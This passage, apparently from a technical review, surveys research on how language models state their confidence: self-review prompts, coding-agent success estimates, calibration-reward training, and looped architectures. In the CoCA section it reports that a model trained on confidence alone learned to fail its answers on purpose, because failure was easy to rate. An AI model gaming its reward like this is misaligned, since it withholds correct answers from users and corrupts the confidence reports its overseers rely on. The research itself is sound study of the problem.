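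Averaged over three models and three benchmarks, the neutral review made calibration slightly worse, while both searches for flaws improved it. DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini became better calibrated, especially on SimpleQA, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet, initially the best calibrated, became more overconfident. The share of its ratings between 90% and 95% nearly doubled.

On one chemistry question, all three models chose a wrong option. o3-mini's confidence was 95% both at first and after the neutral review, but it dropped to 75% when the model was asked to find flaws and to 80% when its first rating was hidden. Claude's confidence, by contrast, rose from 90% to 95% under all three prompts. Its reviews went through the original argument step by step and approved a mistaken rule about the name of the product. A new session adds many forward passes, but the model still relies on the same beliefs about chemistry.

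It isn't clear how well the successful reviews picked out the errors. Every model scored below 40% on SimpleQA, so lowering confidence on every answer would improve ECE there without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Mei and colleagues measured calibration error but not AUROC, so their results can't separate a general drop in confidence from better detection of errors.

### Agents before, during and after a task

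*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) did separate them, using newer models and much longer tasks. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted 100 real software problems from SWE-bench Pro, working as coding agents that search files, edit code and run commands over many steps. A second agent built on the same model then estimated the chance of success.

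Before the task, this second agent could read the code and the problem description. After the task, it could also read the proposed solution, or *patch*. In one version it judged whether the patch was correct, and in another it had to look for bugs before judging.

| Model (tasks solved) | AUROC before | AUROC after | AUROC, bug search | ECE before | ECE after | ECE, bug search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
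| GPT-5.2-Codex (35%) | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (22%) | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (27%) | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.24 |

All three models were far too confident. After seeing the patch, Gemini estimated an average 77% chance of success, but the work succeeded only 22% of the time. Seeing the patch also lowered AUROC slightly in every model, although the agent had strictly more information. With 100 tasks, none of these differences is statistically significant on its own. For example, GPT's AUROC of 0.62 has a 95% interval from 0.50 to 0.75.

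Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch anchors the reviewer. Before starting a task involving a dark-mode setting in a web browser, the agent estimated a 45% chance of success and warned that it might not find the right internal name for the setting without outside documentation. After reading a tidy patch, it raised its estimate to 82%, but the patch failed. The earlier estimate was based on the task's difficulty, and the patch drew attention away from that.

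Estimates made a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the task were no better. As the task progressed, Claude's average estimate fell from 58% to 17%, below its real success rate, and GPT's fell from 67% to 47%. But confidence fell about as much on tasks the models succeeded at as on tasks they failed. Claude's AUROC also dropped, from 0.62 to 0.52, while Gemini's rose from 0.49 to 0.64.

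Looking for bugs improved calibration in all three models but raised the cost per task from $0.23 to $0.52. GPT's confidence fell by nearly the same amount on failed patches (0.12) as on successful ones (0.11), so the search only changed the scale of its estimates. Relabelling its ordinary estimates would have lowered ECE to 0.01 without any search. Confidence fell more on failures than on successes in Gemini (0.18 and 0.05) and Claude (0.16 and 0.08). This suggests that the search found real faults, though again neither difference is significant.

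In one such case, the ordinary reviewer gave 85% to a one-line patch that added a field to a library catalogue's search. The bug-hunting reviewer followed the code further, saw that a later function would drop the field, and gave 25%. The patch failed. Neither reviewer could run the code. Even a few tests would have given them evidence from outside the model's own reasoning.

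## Training a model to state its confidence before or after answering

In most of the experiments so far, a model rated its answers because a researcher asked it to. Developers can also train a model to include a confidence figure in every reply. They then have to choose whether the figure comes before the answer (pre-answer confidence) or after it (post-answer confidence).

Whether a model states its confidence before or after answering, it does so in separate tokens, so the statement doesn't compete with the answer for layers. Researchers therefore can't use these methods to measure how much computation a check in the same pass would take away from the answer. But self-assessment might also take up capacity in the model's weights. The closest available test of this is to train the same model with and without a reward for calibration and compare its accuracy.

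### Two figures, two targets

CALIBER trains a model to state one confidence figure before its reasoning and answer and another after them. Finlay and colleagues argue that each figure needs its own training target.

Suppose that the model attempts a training question ten times and gets it right seven times. When it writes the early figure, it has only the question to go on, so the target is 0.7 in all ten attempts. By the time it writes the late figure it has an answer, and the target is 1 in the seven successful attempts and 0 in the other three. The reward for one attempt is

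reward = c + f + [1 − (p_early − s)²] + [1 − (p_late − c)²]

Here c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, s is the share of attempts that were right, and f is 1 if the reply follows the required format. An attempt that states a confidence of 0.6 early and 0.9 late scores 3.98 if its answer is right and 2.18 if it is wrong. Training then makes the model more likely to produce attempts that scored above the average for that question.

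Swapping the targets would harm the late figure more than the early one. Nothing distinguishes the ten attempts before the model answers, so the best early figure for seven 1s and three 0s is still 0.7, and using 1 or 0 as the target would only add noise. But a late target of 0.7 would be the same for right and wrong answers. In the Canberra and Sydney example, the model would learn to give 60% to both.

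### Why squared error rewards an honest number

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a single term to the usual reward for right answers. Their method, RLCR, has a model reason, answer, analyse its uncertainty in writing and then state a confidence q:

reward = c − (q − c)²

The usual reward depends only on whether the answer is correct, so a lucky guess earns as much as an answer that the model had good reason to give. Damani says in MIT EECS's *Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"* that "the model naturally learns to guess when it is unsure".

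The squared term is a proper scoring rule, like the loss that keeps base models calibrated. If an answer has a chance p of being right, the expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The stated confidence q affects only the (q − p)² term, so the expected penalty is lowest when q equals p. For an answer with a 70% chance of being correct, the expected penalty is 0.21 if the model states 70%, 0.25 if it states 90% and 0.30 if it states 100%. If the penalty were instead the distance between q and c, the expected penalty for the same answer would be 0.7 − 0.4q, which is lowest when the model states 100%.

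If the reward depended only on calibration, a model could avoid any penalty by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. The c term removes this incentive. A model that states its true chance of being correct, p, receives an average reward of p², so an answer with a 60% chance receives 0.36, one with a 40% chance receives 0.16, and a deliberate mistake receives nothing.

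The logarithmic loss is also proper, but it wouldn't work here because its penalty has no upper limit. A model that has a 60% chance of being right and says so would average −0.07, and it would score higher by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence. Damani and colleagues prove that *bounded* proper scoring rules, suitably scaled, reward a model for both giving the answer most likely to be correct and stating its confidence honestly. So calibration training needn't lower accuracy in principle. Whether a network of limited size can learn both equally well is an empirical question.

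### CALIBER's results

Finlay and colleagues compared several combinations of position and target in two models, with 7 and 30 billion parameters. All versions of each model started from the same checkpoint and trained for 500 steps on the same maths problems, with 32 attempts per problem. The versions compared therefore had the same size and depth and used roughly the same training compute.

The table gives results on 1,000 other maths problems. For CALIBER, ECE and AUROC refer to the late figure.

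| Confidence reward | 7B accuracy | 7B ECE | 7B AUROC | 30B accuracy | 30B ECE | 30B AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 76.1% | 0.208 | 0.644 | 75.1% | 0.137 | 0.609 |
| None (accuracy only) | 78.9% | 0.211 | 0.502 | 83.3% | 0.162 | 0.528 |
| Late, this answer (as in RLCR) | 78.6% | 0.092 | 0.753 | 82.6% | 0.029 | 0.807 |
| Late, share of attempts | 79.3% | 0.079 | 0.793 | 82.7% | 0.039 | 0.787 |
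| Late, average of the two targets | 78.9% | 0.059 | 0.780 | 81.7% | 0.027 | 0.811 |
| Early, share of attempts | 80.1% | 0.070 | 0.681 | 82.8% | 0.023 | 0.508 |
| Early and late (CALIBER) | 78.0% | 0.028 | 0.806 | 81.7% | 0.022 | 0.797 |

Training on accuracy alone left both models' stated confidence almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. Most of the confidence rewards made it much more useful while lowering accuracy by no more than 1.6 points. In the 30B model, all five versions trained with confidence rewards were slightly less accurate than the accuracy-only version. The rewards may therefore reduce accuracy slightly, but gaps of about a point on 1,000 problems could be chance, and all five gaps are measured against the same accuracy-only result.

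Another likely cause of CALIBER's 0.9-point deficit in the 7B model is that training rewarded right answers in only the last 100 of 500 steps. Finlay and colleagues first trained on the reward for the early confidence figure alone, for 400 steps in the 7B model and 100 in the 30B. They did this to make the figures vary, because if every attempt at a question states the same figure, all the attempts earn the same reward for it and training has nothing to reinforce. In a control run with the two targets swapped, right answers were rewarded throughout, and accuracy was 79.3%.

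The calibration results probably look a little better than they should, because the researchers picked each version's best checkpoint by its ECE and AUROC on these same 1,000 problems. But CALIBER also had the lowest ECE in both models on TriviaQA and GPQA, which the researchers did not use to pick checkpoints. Its accuracy on those two benchmarks was 0.4 to 1.9 points below the accuracy-only version's, and its AUROC ranged from 0.59 (7B, GPQA) to 0.86 (30B, TriviaQA). On SimpleQA, where every version got about 5% right, CALIBER's ECE was still high, at 0.30 in the 7B model and 0.40 in the 30B.

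The 30B model did much worse on GPQA after calibration training with the RLCR reward, getting 42.8% of the questions right, compared with 59.9% after accuracy-only training. The cause is unclear. The 7B model showed no such drop, and no other reward lowered the 30B model's score on this test by more than 4.2 points.

Finlay and colleagues report the confidence stated before answering only as averages, which are discouraging for the 30B model. On maths, its confidence averaged 94% before problems it got right and 91% before problems it got wrong. On SimpleQA, it averaged 88% in both cases, although the model got only 5% right. For the 7B model, which had four times as much initial training on stating this confidence, the maths averages were 79% before right answers and 63% before wrong ones.

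The late figures separated right from wrong answers more clearly, averaging 87% and 65% on maths in the 30B model. One problem from the 7B model illustrates how reasoning can change the estimate. Someone catches the flu, 196 people have it after two rounds of infection, and the question is how many people each person infects per round. The model began at 80%. It then set up the wrong equation, got about 13.5, guessed 14 because the answer had to be a whole number, and lowered its confidence to 30%. (The answer is 13, since 14 × 14 = 196.)

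### Stating confidence first

In the 30B model, the version that stated its confidence only at the start had an ECE of 0.023 but an AUROC of 0.51, so it was giving nearly the same figure every time. But this version left out an important part of the method it was based on. That method is CoCA, from Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Before Answering*. It rewards the two parts of a reply separately:

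reward for the confidence tokens = −(q − s)²

reward for the answer tokens = c

In their experiments, Finlay and colleagues added up all the rewards and applied the total to the whole reply, so a good answer could lose some of its reward because the confidence figure before it was poor. CoCA applies each reward only to the tokens it evaluates. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) also scores the answer and the text about confidence separately, and trains the confidence figure by direct regression.

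Li and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen2.5 on maths and tested them on maths, programming and factual questions. The "asked for confidence" column shows how accurate the accuracy-trained models were when they also had to state their confidence.

| Model and test | Accuracy-only training | Accuracy-only, asked for confidence | CoCA | CoCA's ECE | CoCA's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, maths | 39.4% | 30.9% | 36.9% | 0.09 | 0.82 |
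| 1.5B, code | 57.2% | 39.0% | 46.7% | 0.09 | 0.72 |
| 1.5B, facts | 19.8% | 16.8% | 18.9% | 0.09 | 0.71 |
| 3B, maths | 46.5% | 42.9% | 44.9% | 0.09 | 0.88 |
| 3B, code | 69.0% | 34.6% | 67.4% | 0.28 | 0.67 |
| 3B, facts | 26.0% | 23.9% | 24.7% | 0.14 | 0.73 |
| 7B, maths | 50.2% | 51.5% | 47.9% | 0.10 | 0.71 |
| 7B, code | 76.6% | 76.1% | 76.6% | 0.16 | 0.72 |
| 7B, facts | 31.4% | 30.7% | 28.9% | 0.26 | 0.69 |

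Without a confidence reward, the models' stated confidence had AUROCs between 0.34 and 0.63, and CoCA improved discrimination in all nine comparisons. In eight of them, its accuracy was lower than that of accuracy-only training. The largest loss was 10 points on code, in the smallest model. Although one would expect this if self-assessment took up scarce capacity, merely asking that model for its confidence lowered its code accuracy by 18 points, and the 3B model's by 34. Stating a confidence apparently disrupts a small model's programming, and CoCA's training reduces the loss.

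The 7B model's drop in maths accuracy comes from very few questions. Half of the maths average comes from two AIME competitions with 30 problems each, on which the CoCA model got four fewer right in total. On the 500-problem MATH-500, it scored 4.8 points higher. Its drop on TriviaQA, from 59.1% to 53.9%, is stronger evidence of a loss in accuracy.

Li and colleagues also tried training for accuracy first and then for confidence alone. The model learned to make its responses fail, because a predictable failure is easy to rate. RLCR's reward closes this loophole. When asked to find x so that the vectors (2, 1) and (x, −1) are parallel, for example, the model stated a confidence of 0.003 and then asked for more context. Like excessive caution, this loss of accuracy is unrelated to the model's capacity.

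### ConfTuner trains the number directly

RLCR, CoCA and CALIBER all learn from figures that the model happens to write. ConfTuner instead adjusts the probability of every figure it could have written. In *ConfTuner*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) (a different Li and a different Wu) have a model answer a question and then choose a number from 0 to N, where N is 100 or 9. The loss, which they call the *tokenized Brier score*, is

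loss = Σ qᵢ × (c − i/N)²

where qᵢ is the probability that the model writes the number i, and the sum runs over all the numbers. Suppose that the answer is right and the model is equally likely to write 90 or 50 out of 100. The loss is 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.13, and training can lower it by moving probability from 50 to 90. If the model's chance of being right is two thirds, the expected loss is lowest when all the probability is on 67.

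The method needs only one answer per question. Training used 2,000 questions and took about four minutes on four graphics processors. The table gives averages over five sets of questions, before and after training.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.8% → 57.5% | 0.28 → 0.11 | 0.59 → 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 56.7% → 56.1% | 0.38 → 0.29 | 0.62 → 0.69 |
| Ministral 8B | 53.9% → 53.3% | 0.44 → 0.19 | 0.52 → 0.68 |

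The loss depends only on the stated confidence, but training adjusts weights that also affect the answers. Accuracy fell by 3 to 6 points in all three models on StrategyQA, whose questions require unstated reasoning steps, but rose in two of them on TruthfulQA. The comparison model has the same size and depth but had no extra training, so training compute isn't matched. A fairer comparison would give it four minutes of some other fine-tuning.

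### When confidence ignores the answer

Waiting until after the answer to state confidence helps only if the stated confidence depends on that answer. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) describes ADVICE, a method whose developers attribute overconfidence partly to confidence figures that don't take the generated answer into account. It also describes ORCE, which optimises answers and confidence separately and aligns their rank order. Getting that order right would improve discrimination.

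ConfTuner compared having its trained Llama model state its confidence before and after answering. Stating confidence first gave an average AUROC of 0.64, compared with 0.67 when the answer came first, and an ECE of 0.18 instead of 0.11. Even this modest gap may overstate the benefit of answering first, because the model was trained only to state its confidence after answering.

The CALIBER experiments also suggest that seeing the answer improves a model's confidence estimate less than one might expect. Training the confidence stated after answering to match the share of attempts that were right teaches a model to ignore which answer it gave. Yet on TriviaQA this version had a higher AUROC than CALIBER in both models (0.84 against 0.81, and 0.87 against 0.86). Correctness in these tests probably varied mostly between easy and hard questions, rather than between repeated answers to the same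 question. The sampling settings favoured likely tokens, so repeated attempts would often have agreed.

When Finlay and colleagues swapped CALIBER's two targets, the 30B model's expected calibration error (ECE) on TriviaQA rose from 0.11 to 0.26, but the 7B model's ECE on maths fell slightly.

Newer models can state well-calibrated confidence without added calibration training. Meyer and colleagues asked DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 to answer 99 trivia questions and state their confidence in the same reply. The models got 91% and 92% right, with ECEs of 0.03 and 0.05 and AUROCs of 0.96 and 0.94. These figures are rough because the models made only nine and eight errors. The researchers also kept the answers fixed and asked for confidence again in equivalent wording. Depending on the model and the wording, confidence crossed an 80% threshold for 4% to 9% of the answers, which would change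 how a system using that threshold handled them.

### The cost in accuracy

RLCR's original experiments are among the better-controlled tests, because both versions started from the same Qwen2.5 7B base model and trained on the same 20,000 questions from HotpotQA. These questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, and the researchers sometimes removed paragraphs that the model needed. The averages in the lower row cover six other sets of questions.

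| Test | Accuracy, accuracy-only → RLCR | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 63.0% → 62.1% | 0.37 → 0.03 | 0.50 → 0.69 |
| Other questions | 53.9% → 56.2% | 0.46 → 0.21 | 0.50 → 0.68 |

The RLCR model writes more because it analyses its uncertainty before giving a confidence score. But this analysis comes after the answer, so it can't directly help the model find a better answer.

A separate maths version lost a lot of accuracy on other subjects. Damani and colleagues had first trained it to imitate 500 written analyses of uncertainty, and they suspect this made it forget other things. The choice of reward may matter less than these training details. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines a Brier reward with rewards based on how many questions a model can answer at a given tolerance for risk, and reports that removing the Brier reward had little effect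 or even helped.

Across all four methods, accuracy usually drops by zero to three points, while ECE often falls by more than half. Some accuracy losses are larger, but they don't consistently follow model size. The 17-point drop on GPQA occurred in the largest model, at 30B. This suggests that a general shortage of capacity isn't the cause, but none of these experiments varied depth separately from width, so they could have missed a loss that occurs only in shallow networks.

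### What each position is good for

A model needs few tokens to state its confidence before answering. Li and colleagues compared their method, CoCA, with RLCR on the same 7B model, after training each for half a pass through the maths data. CoCA stated its confidence within about 10 tokens, while RLCR needed an average of 840 tokens on maths, 209 on code and 122 on factual questions. If a system passed 30 maths questions to a stronger model because of low confidence, it would first use about 300 tokens on them with CoCA and 25,000 with RLCR.

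| Test | CoCA accuracy | CoCA AUROC | RLCR accuracy | RLCR AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 49.9% | 0.73 | 49.0% | 0.85 |
| Code | 77.5% | 0.74 | 74.5% | 0.67 |
| Facts | 29.0% | 0.70 | 25.2% | 0.67 |

RLCR's confidence, stated after the answer, did better than CoCA's, stated before it, on maths, where the written solution gives the most evidence of whether the answer is right. The small AIME sets exaggerate this lead; on MATH-500, AUROC was 0.91 for RLCR and 0.86 for CoCA. On code and factual questions, CoCA did slightly better even though it judged without a written answer, so RLCR evidently gained little from having one.

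An early confidence figure also lets the system send the question to another model, run a search or allow more time for reasoning before it answers. An early figure might have kept Haiku from opening with "One notable paper by Andrej Karpathy is". A late figure arrives after the answer is written, when the system can only flag the answer, retract it or try again. If the answer appears on screen as the model writes it, the user may already have read a wrong answer by then. A program can hold back the reply until the figure is ready, but then the user has to wait.

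Revising an answer can still be worthwhile. In the ConfTuner experiments, GPT-4o revised Llama's least confident answers. Accuracy on HotpotQA was up to 9.3% higher when those answers were selected using ConfTuner's confidence scores than when the same number were selected using the untrained model's scores.

A system that acts only on the early confidence estimate will sometimes intervene unnecessarily. When asked whose secretary Della Street was, the 7B CALIBER model first gave a confidence of 20%, low enough for many systems to start a search. It then recalled a television series about a defence attorney, answered "Perry Mason" and raised its confidence to 90%.

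## Looped models: giving the same layers more turns

Training a model to state its confidence does not add layers. A looped model gets around that limit by running the same layers several times before it writes a token, which is one of the remedies Batson suggested. Extra loops make models much more accurate. But in the most direct test so far, *SanSi* (Gan, Lee and Kang, 2026) found that the extra loops barely improve a model's ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

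### How the loop works

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained a looped model that has only eight separate layers. It produces a token as follows:

1. Two opening layers turn the text into hidden states.
2. A block of four layers combines these with a second set of hidden states, which starts out as random numbers, and updates the second set.
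3. The block runs again on its own output. It also receives the result of step 1 again, so the question stays available on every loop.
4. After the last loop, two closing layers turn the hidden states into probabilities for the next token.

With T loops, the computation passes through 2 + 4T + 2 layers, or 132 when T is 32. The researchers varied T at random during training, with an average of about 32, so the finished model can run with different numbers of loops.

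*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents the Ouro models, which have a simpler design that repeats the whole stack of layers. The smaller model has 1.4 billion parameters and 24 layers, and the larger has 2.6 billion parameters and 48 layers. Both normally run the stack four times, so they apply 96 and 192 layers in sequence.

In the earlier 40-layer example, a second loop would feed "Austin" back into layer 1, so L in the layer budget becomes the number of layers times the number of loops. Looping should also help when a network stores facts in the wrong order for a question, because the second loop repeats a lookup that came too early in the first.

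But looping doesn't let a model store more facts. When Zhu and colleagues trained small models on invented biographies, the models stored about two bits per parameter with or without loops. So if a model never learned who wrote a paper, extra loops won't let it check whether it has named the right author.

Loops did help models combine what they had stored. On the hardest set of nested arithmetic problems, a three-layer network got 11.0% right, and one that ran its three layers four times got 92.2%. A network with 12 separate layers has the same number of sequential steps and more parameters, but with the same training it got 34.8%. Repeating the layers apparently made the procedure easier to learn, beyond the benefit of extra depth.

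### What extra loops gain and cost

The table gives the accuracy of Ouro models trained with four loops. The last row shows how a version trained to reason in writing scored on problems from the AIME maths competition.

| Model and test | 1 loop | 2 loops | 3 loops | 4 loops | 8 loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4B, MMLU | 41.2% | 60.4% | 66.7% | 67.5% | 64.5% |
| 2.6B, MMLU | 51.6% | 67.6% | 73.6% | 74.6% | 72.2% |
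| 2.6B reasoning, AIME 2024 | 3.0% | 52.0% | 70.3% | 64.7% | 39.0% |

The second loop brings most of the gain. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) reports similarly diminishing returns in models that repeat a four-layer block up to 12 times. Accuracy grew with the logarithm of the effective depth, so each doubling of depth added about the same amount.

An Ouro model's accuracy falls when it runs more loops than it was trained with. The extra loops evidently keep changing the hidden states in ways that spoil right answers, rather than only checking a finished answer. Developers therefore can't add a check to a trained Ouro model just by running more loops.

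Each loop also takes time. In Gan and colleagues' tests, eight loops took 7.7 times as much processor time as one. Memory use can grow too, because each loop produces its own set of the data that attention stores about earlier tokens. Zhu and colleagues found that Ouro needed all four loops' sets for the prompt, but could keep only the last loop's set for the tokens it wrote, with almost no loss on school maths.

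Looped models are also harder to train. Ouro's training began with eight loops but became unstable, so the researchers cut the number to four. In one of Geiping and colleagues' failed attempts, the network learned to ignore the previous loop's result, so 32 loops did no better than one.

### Deciding when to stop

A looped model can run a fixed number of loops or stop when some signal tells it to. Geiping and colleagues compare the next-token probabilities after successive loops, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

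difference = Σ p × ln(p / q)

Here p and q are a token's probabilities after two successive loops, and the sum runs over all tokens. The model stops when the difference falls below 0.0005. If only two tokens are possible, a change from 87% to 88% for one of them is just small enough for the model to stop. The model needed about 3.5 more loops on questions about moral scenarios than on high-school maths. Stopping early hardly affected its score in a test of conversation.

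Ouro has a learned *exit gate*, a small addition to the network that gives a probability of stopping, λ, after each loop. The model stops once the cumulative probability reaches a threshold that the user sets:

probability of having stopped by loop n = 1 − (1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂)…(1 − λₙ)

If the gate gives 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 after the first three loops, the cumulative probabilities are 0.10, 0.37 and 0.69. With a threshold of 0.5, the model stops after the third loop.

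In the last stage of the gate's training, Zhu and colleagues froze the rest of the model and measured how much each loop had lowered the loss on the next token. The gate learned to continue after a large improvement and became more likely to stop after a small one. On MMLU, the 1.4B model got about 66% right with an average of 2.5 loops, close to its score with four loops.

Neither rule tests whether the answer is right. If the model gives the correct token a probability of 1% after both the second and third loops, the third loop has brought no improvement, so the gate's training favours stopping even though the answer is still wrong.

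### Confidence that an answer won't change

Researchers met the same distinction earlier, when they tried to make ordinary transformers use fewer layers. Schuster, Fisch and colleagues (2022), in *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling*, developed CALM, which lets a model write a token from an intermediate layer if its confidence there passes a threshold. They compared three measures of confidence:

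- the gap between the two highest token probabilities at that layer
- the similarity between the hidden states of successive layers
- the output of a small classifier, trained to predict whether the layer's top token matches the final layer's.

The researchers tested the method on a model with eight layers in the part that writes the text. An ideal rule, which stopped as soon as the top token matched the final one, used an average of only 1.5 layers per token to summarise news articles, with almost no loss of quality. Of the three practical measures, the probability gap usually saved the most layers, and it made translation up to 2.8 times as fast.

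CALM also comes with a statistical guarantee. The user limits how much the early-stopped output may differ from the full model's output on average, and the method chooses a threshold that stays within that limit with 95% probability. A second version compares both outputs with reference answers and limits only the extra errors that early stopping causes. Neither version counts mistakes that the full model would make anyway.

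So CALM estimates the first of these probabilities, while a user deciding whether to trust an answer needs the second:

P(current answer = final answer)

P(final answer = correct answer)

Suppose a network's top answer for Barack Obama's birthplace is "Chicago" from layer 3 onwards. The probability that its layer-3 answer matches its final answer is 1, and the probability that the answer is correct is 0. CALM would be right to stop at layer 3, since the remaining layers would leave the wrong answer unchanged.

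Answers that settle late are still more likely to be wrong, because they tend to be answers to hard questions. In a looped model with eight loops, Gan and colleagues found that 82% of the answers that never changed after the first loop were right, compared with 36% of those that changed on the last loop. But for 61% of the model's mistakes, its answer was wrong after every loop, so waiting for a stable answer would not have exposed them.

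### Accuracy and discrimination, loop by loop

Gan and colleagues built SanSi from the smaller Ouro model. SanSi chooses among options listed in the prompt and gives a probability for each, without writing out reasoning. The researchers kept Ouro's weights fixed and trained added weights to give good probabilities after each of eight loops, with a loss that combined cross-entropy and the Brier score. They could then run all eight loops on each of 10,027 test questions and read the answer after each loop.

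| Measure | After 1 loop | After 8 loops |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 58.4% | 72.0% |
| Average confidence in right answers | 77% | 87% |
| Average confidence in wrong answers | 57% | 66% |
| AUROC, right against wrong answers | 0.760 | 0.795 |
| ECE | 0.105 | 0.093 |
| AUROC, questions with and without key evidence | 0.835 | 0.935 |

Accuracy rose by nearly 14 points, while the AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones rose by only 0.035. The extra loops caused the gain in accuracy, since a version trained and run with a single loop got 58.6%. In this model, at least, extra computation mostly improves the answers.

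The AUROC may understate the improvement, because the two figures cover different mistakes. If later loops correct the answers the model was least sure of, the remaining mistakes are the more confident ones, which are harder to detect. The model could then become better at recognising any given mistake while its AUROC hardly changed. A cleaner test would fix the answer in advance and measure, after each loop, the model's confidence that it is correct.

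The last row of the table shows a larger gain, on questions where the key evidence was missing from the prompt. A good model should spread its probability evenly over the options for these questions, and SanSi got much better at this with more loops. The network can detect missing evidence by reasoning about the prompt, but to detect that it has recalled a wrong fact, it needs another stored fact, which loops can't supply.

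Calibration was best after the third loop, with an ECE of 0.082 and an accuracy of 70.4%. After that, most answers stayed the same but confidence kept rising, much as it can during long written reasoning. In one case the model gave the right answer a probability of 98% after the first loop but only 11% after the eighth. Averaging each option's probability over all eight loops cut the ECE to 0.044 and left accuracy almost unchanged.

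*Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026) found that the effect of looping on the calibration of next-token predictions depends on the model. In two Ouro models trained for reasoning, expected calibration error rose from 0.13–0.14 after the first loop to 0.18–0.21 after the last. It barely changed in Parcae and Rec-OLMo, two looped models with a different design. Looping therefore does not always make a model more overconfident.

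Gan and colleagues also tried four stopping rules on SanSi's stored probabilities. One was close to Batson's suggestion of looping until the model is confident enough. It did no better than running the same number of loops on every question, because confidence also rises on wrong answers. Ouro's exit gate did better, keeping the full 72.0% accuracy with an average of 4.5 loops.

The loops supply extra sequential steps, as the researchers showed with chains of statements such as "Bert says that Omar tells the truth, and Ben says that Bert lies". They counted a model as handling a chain length if it got at least 75% right at that length and every shorter one. After training on chains of up to eight steps, SanSi handled three steps with one loop, six with two and 11 with four. An ordinary model with three times as many parameters handled three steps.

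So SanSi had enough depth to check its answer, but it wasn't trained to judge that answer separately. The prompt also included the answer options, as in the test of Gemma's refusals, so these results don't test Batson's conjecture directly. Nobody has yet run the same comparison on answers that a looped model has to recall without being given options.

### Reading correctness from the loops

SanSi's confidence is the probability of its chosen option, so these tests could miss an assessment that exists only in the hidden states. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Jan Kirin used probes to look for such an assessment in a version of the larger Ouro model that was further trained in reasoning, keeping its weights fixed.

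The model answered 599 logic questions, four times each. In a typical question, it gets some facts and rules about an engine, the rain and a valve, and must decide whether "the valve is closed" is true, false or unknown. The probe's input was hidden states from three layers on all four loops, averaged over the prompt and the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning.

An earlier test used the reasoning up to the line with the final answer, but on one set of questions, 56% of the answers already contained the correct conclusion before that line. For the new test, Kirin kept only answers with no conclusion in the first 48 tokens. He fixed the rule for detecting a conclusion before generating any data, and chose the cut-off without looking at which answers were right. He also kept all four answers to a question in the same split, so the probe was never tested on a question used in its training.

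| Predictor | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Probabilities of the tokens written so far | 0.515 |
| Simple classifier based on the words in the same text | 0.641 |
| Probe on the hidden states | 0.758 |
| DeBERTa, a language model fine-tuned to read the same text | 0.770 |

DeBERTa's lead over the probe is well within the margin of error, since only 45 of the 412 test answers were wrong. The lead also reversed when Kirin graded each reply by its first final answer instead of its last, with DeBERTa's AUROC falling to 0.523 and the probe's rising to 0.777.

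Part of the signal comes from the difficulty of the question. On 1,164 harder questions, token probabilities combined with simple facts about each question, such as its length, were as good at predicting success as the hidden states were. But difficulty can't explain a difference between a right and a wrong answer to the same question, and the probe still rated the right answer higher in 74% of 73 such pairs.

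But a simple classifier that saw only the words did equally well on those pairs. Both seem to have detected that wrong answers tend to reach their conclusions sooner. This was true in 78% of a larger set of pairs from the same questions, and the probe did little better than chance on the rest. The hidden states therefore contain early signs of failure, but many of these signs are also visible in the text. The study gives no evidence that the model uses these signs to judge itself. When Kirin pushed the hidden states in directions derived from the probes, the model's success rate didn't consistently change.

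In a separate test, Kirin gave the model finished answers from several subjects and trained probes to pick the best answer in each group, where guessing would succeed 28% of the time. At layer 8, the probe picked correctly 40% of the time on the first loop, 56% on the second and 63% on the third. So an assessment of written answers becomes easier to read with each loop. However, the model also gets better at answering over the same loops, so the probe may be benefiting from the model's better understanding of the question.

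Kirin also tested whether a model could use predicted difficulty to decide how many loops to give each question. A probe on the first loop predicted the smallest number of loops that would be enough. He compared the probe's choices with random assignment that kept the same number of questions at one, two, three and four loops. The probe's choices were not clearly better at any of 19 overall budgets, and those of Ouro's exit gate were better at only one. With only 50 test questions, he could have missed a modest benefit.
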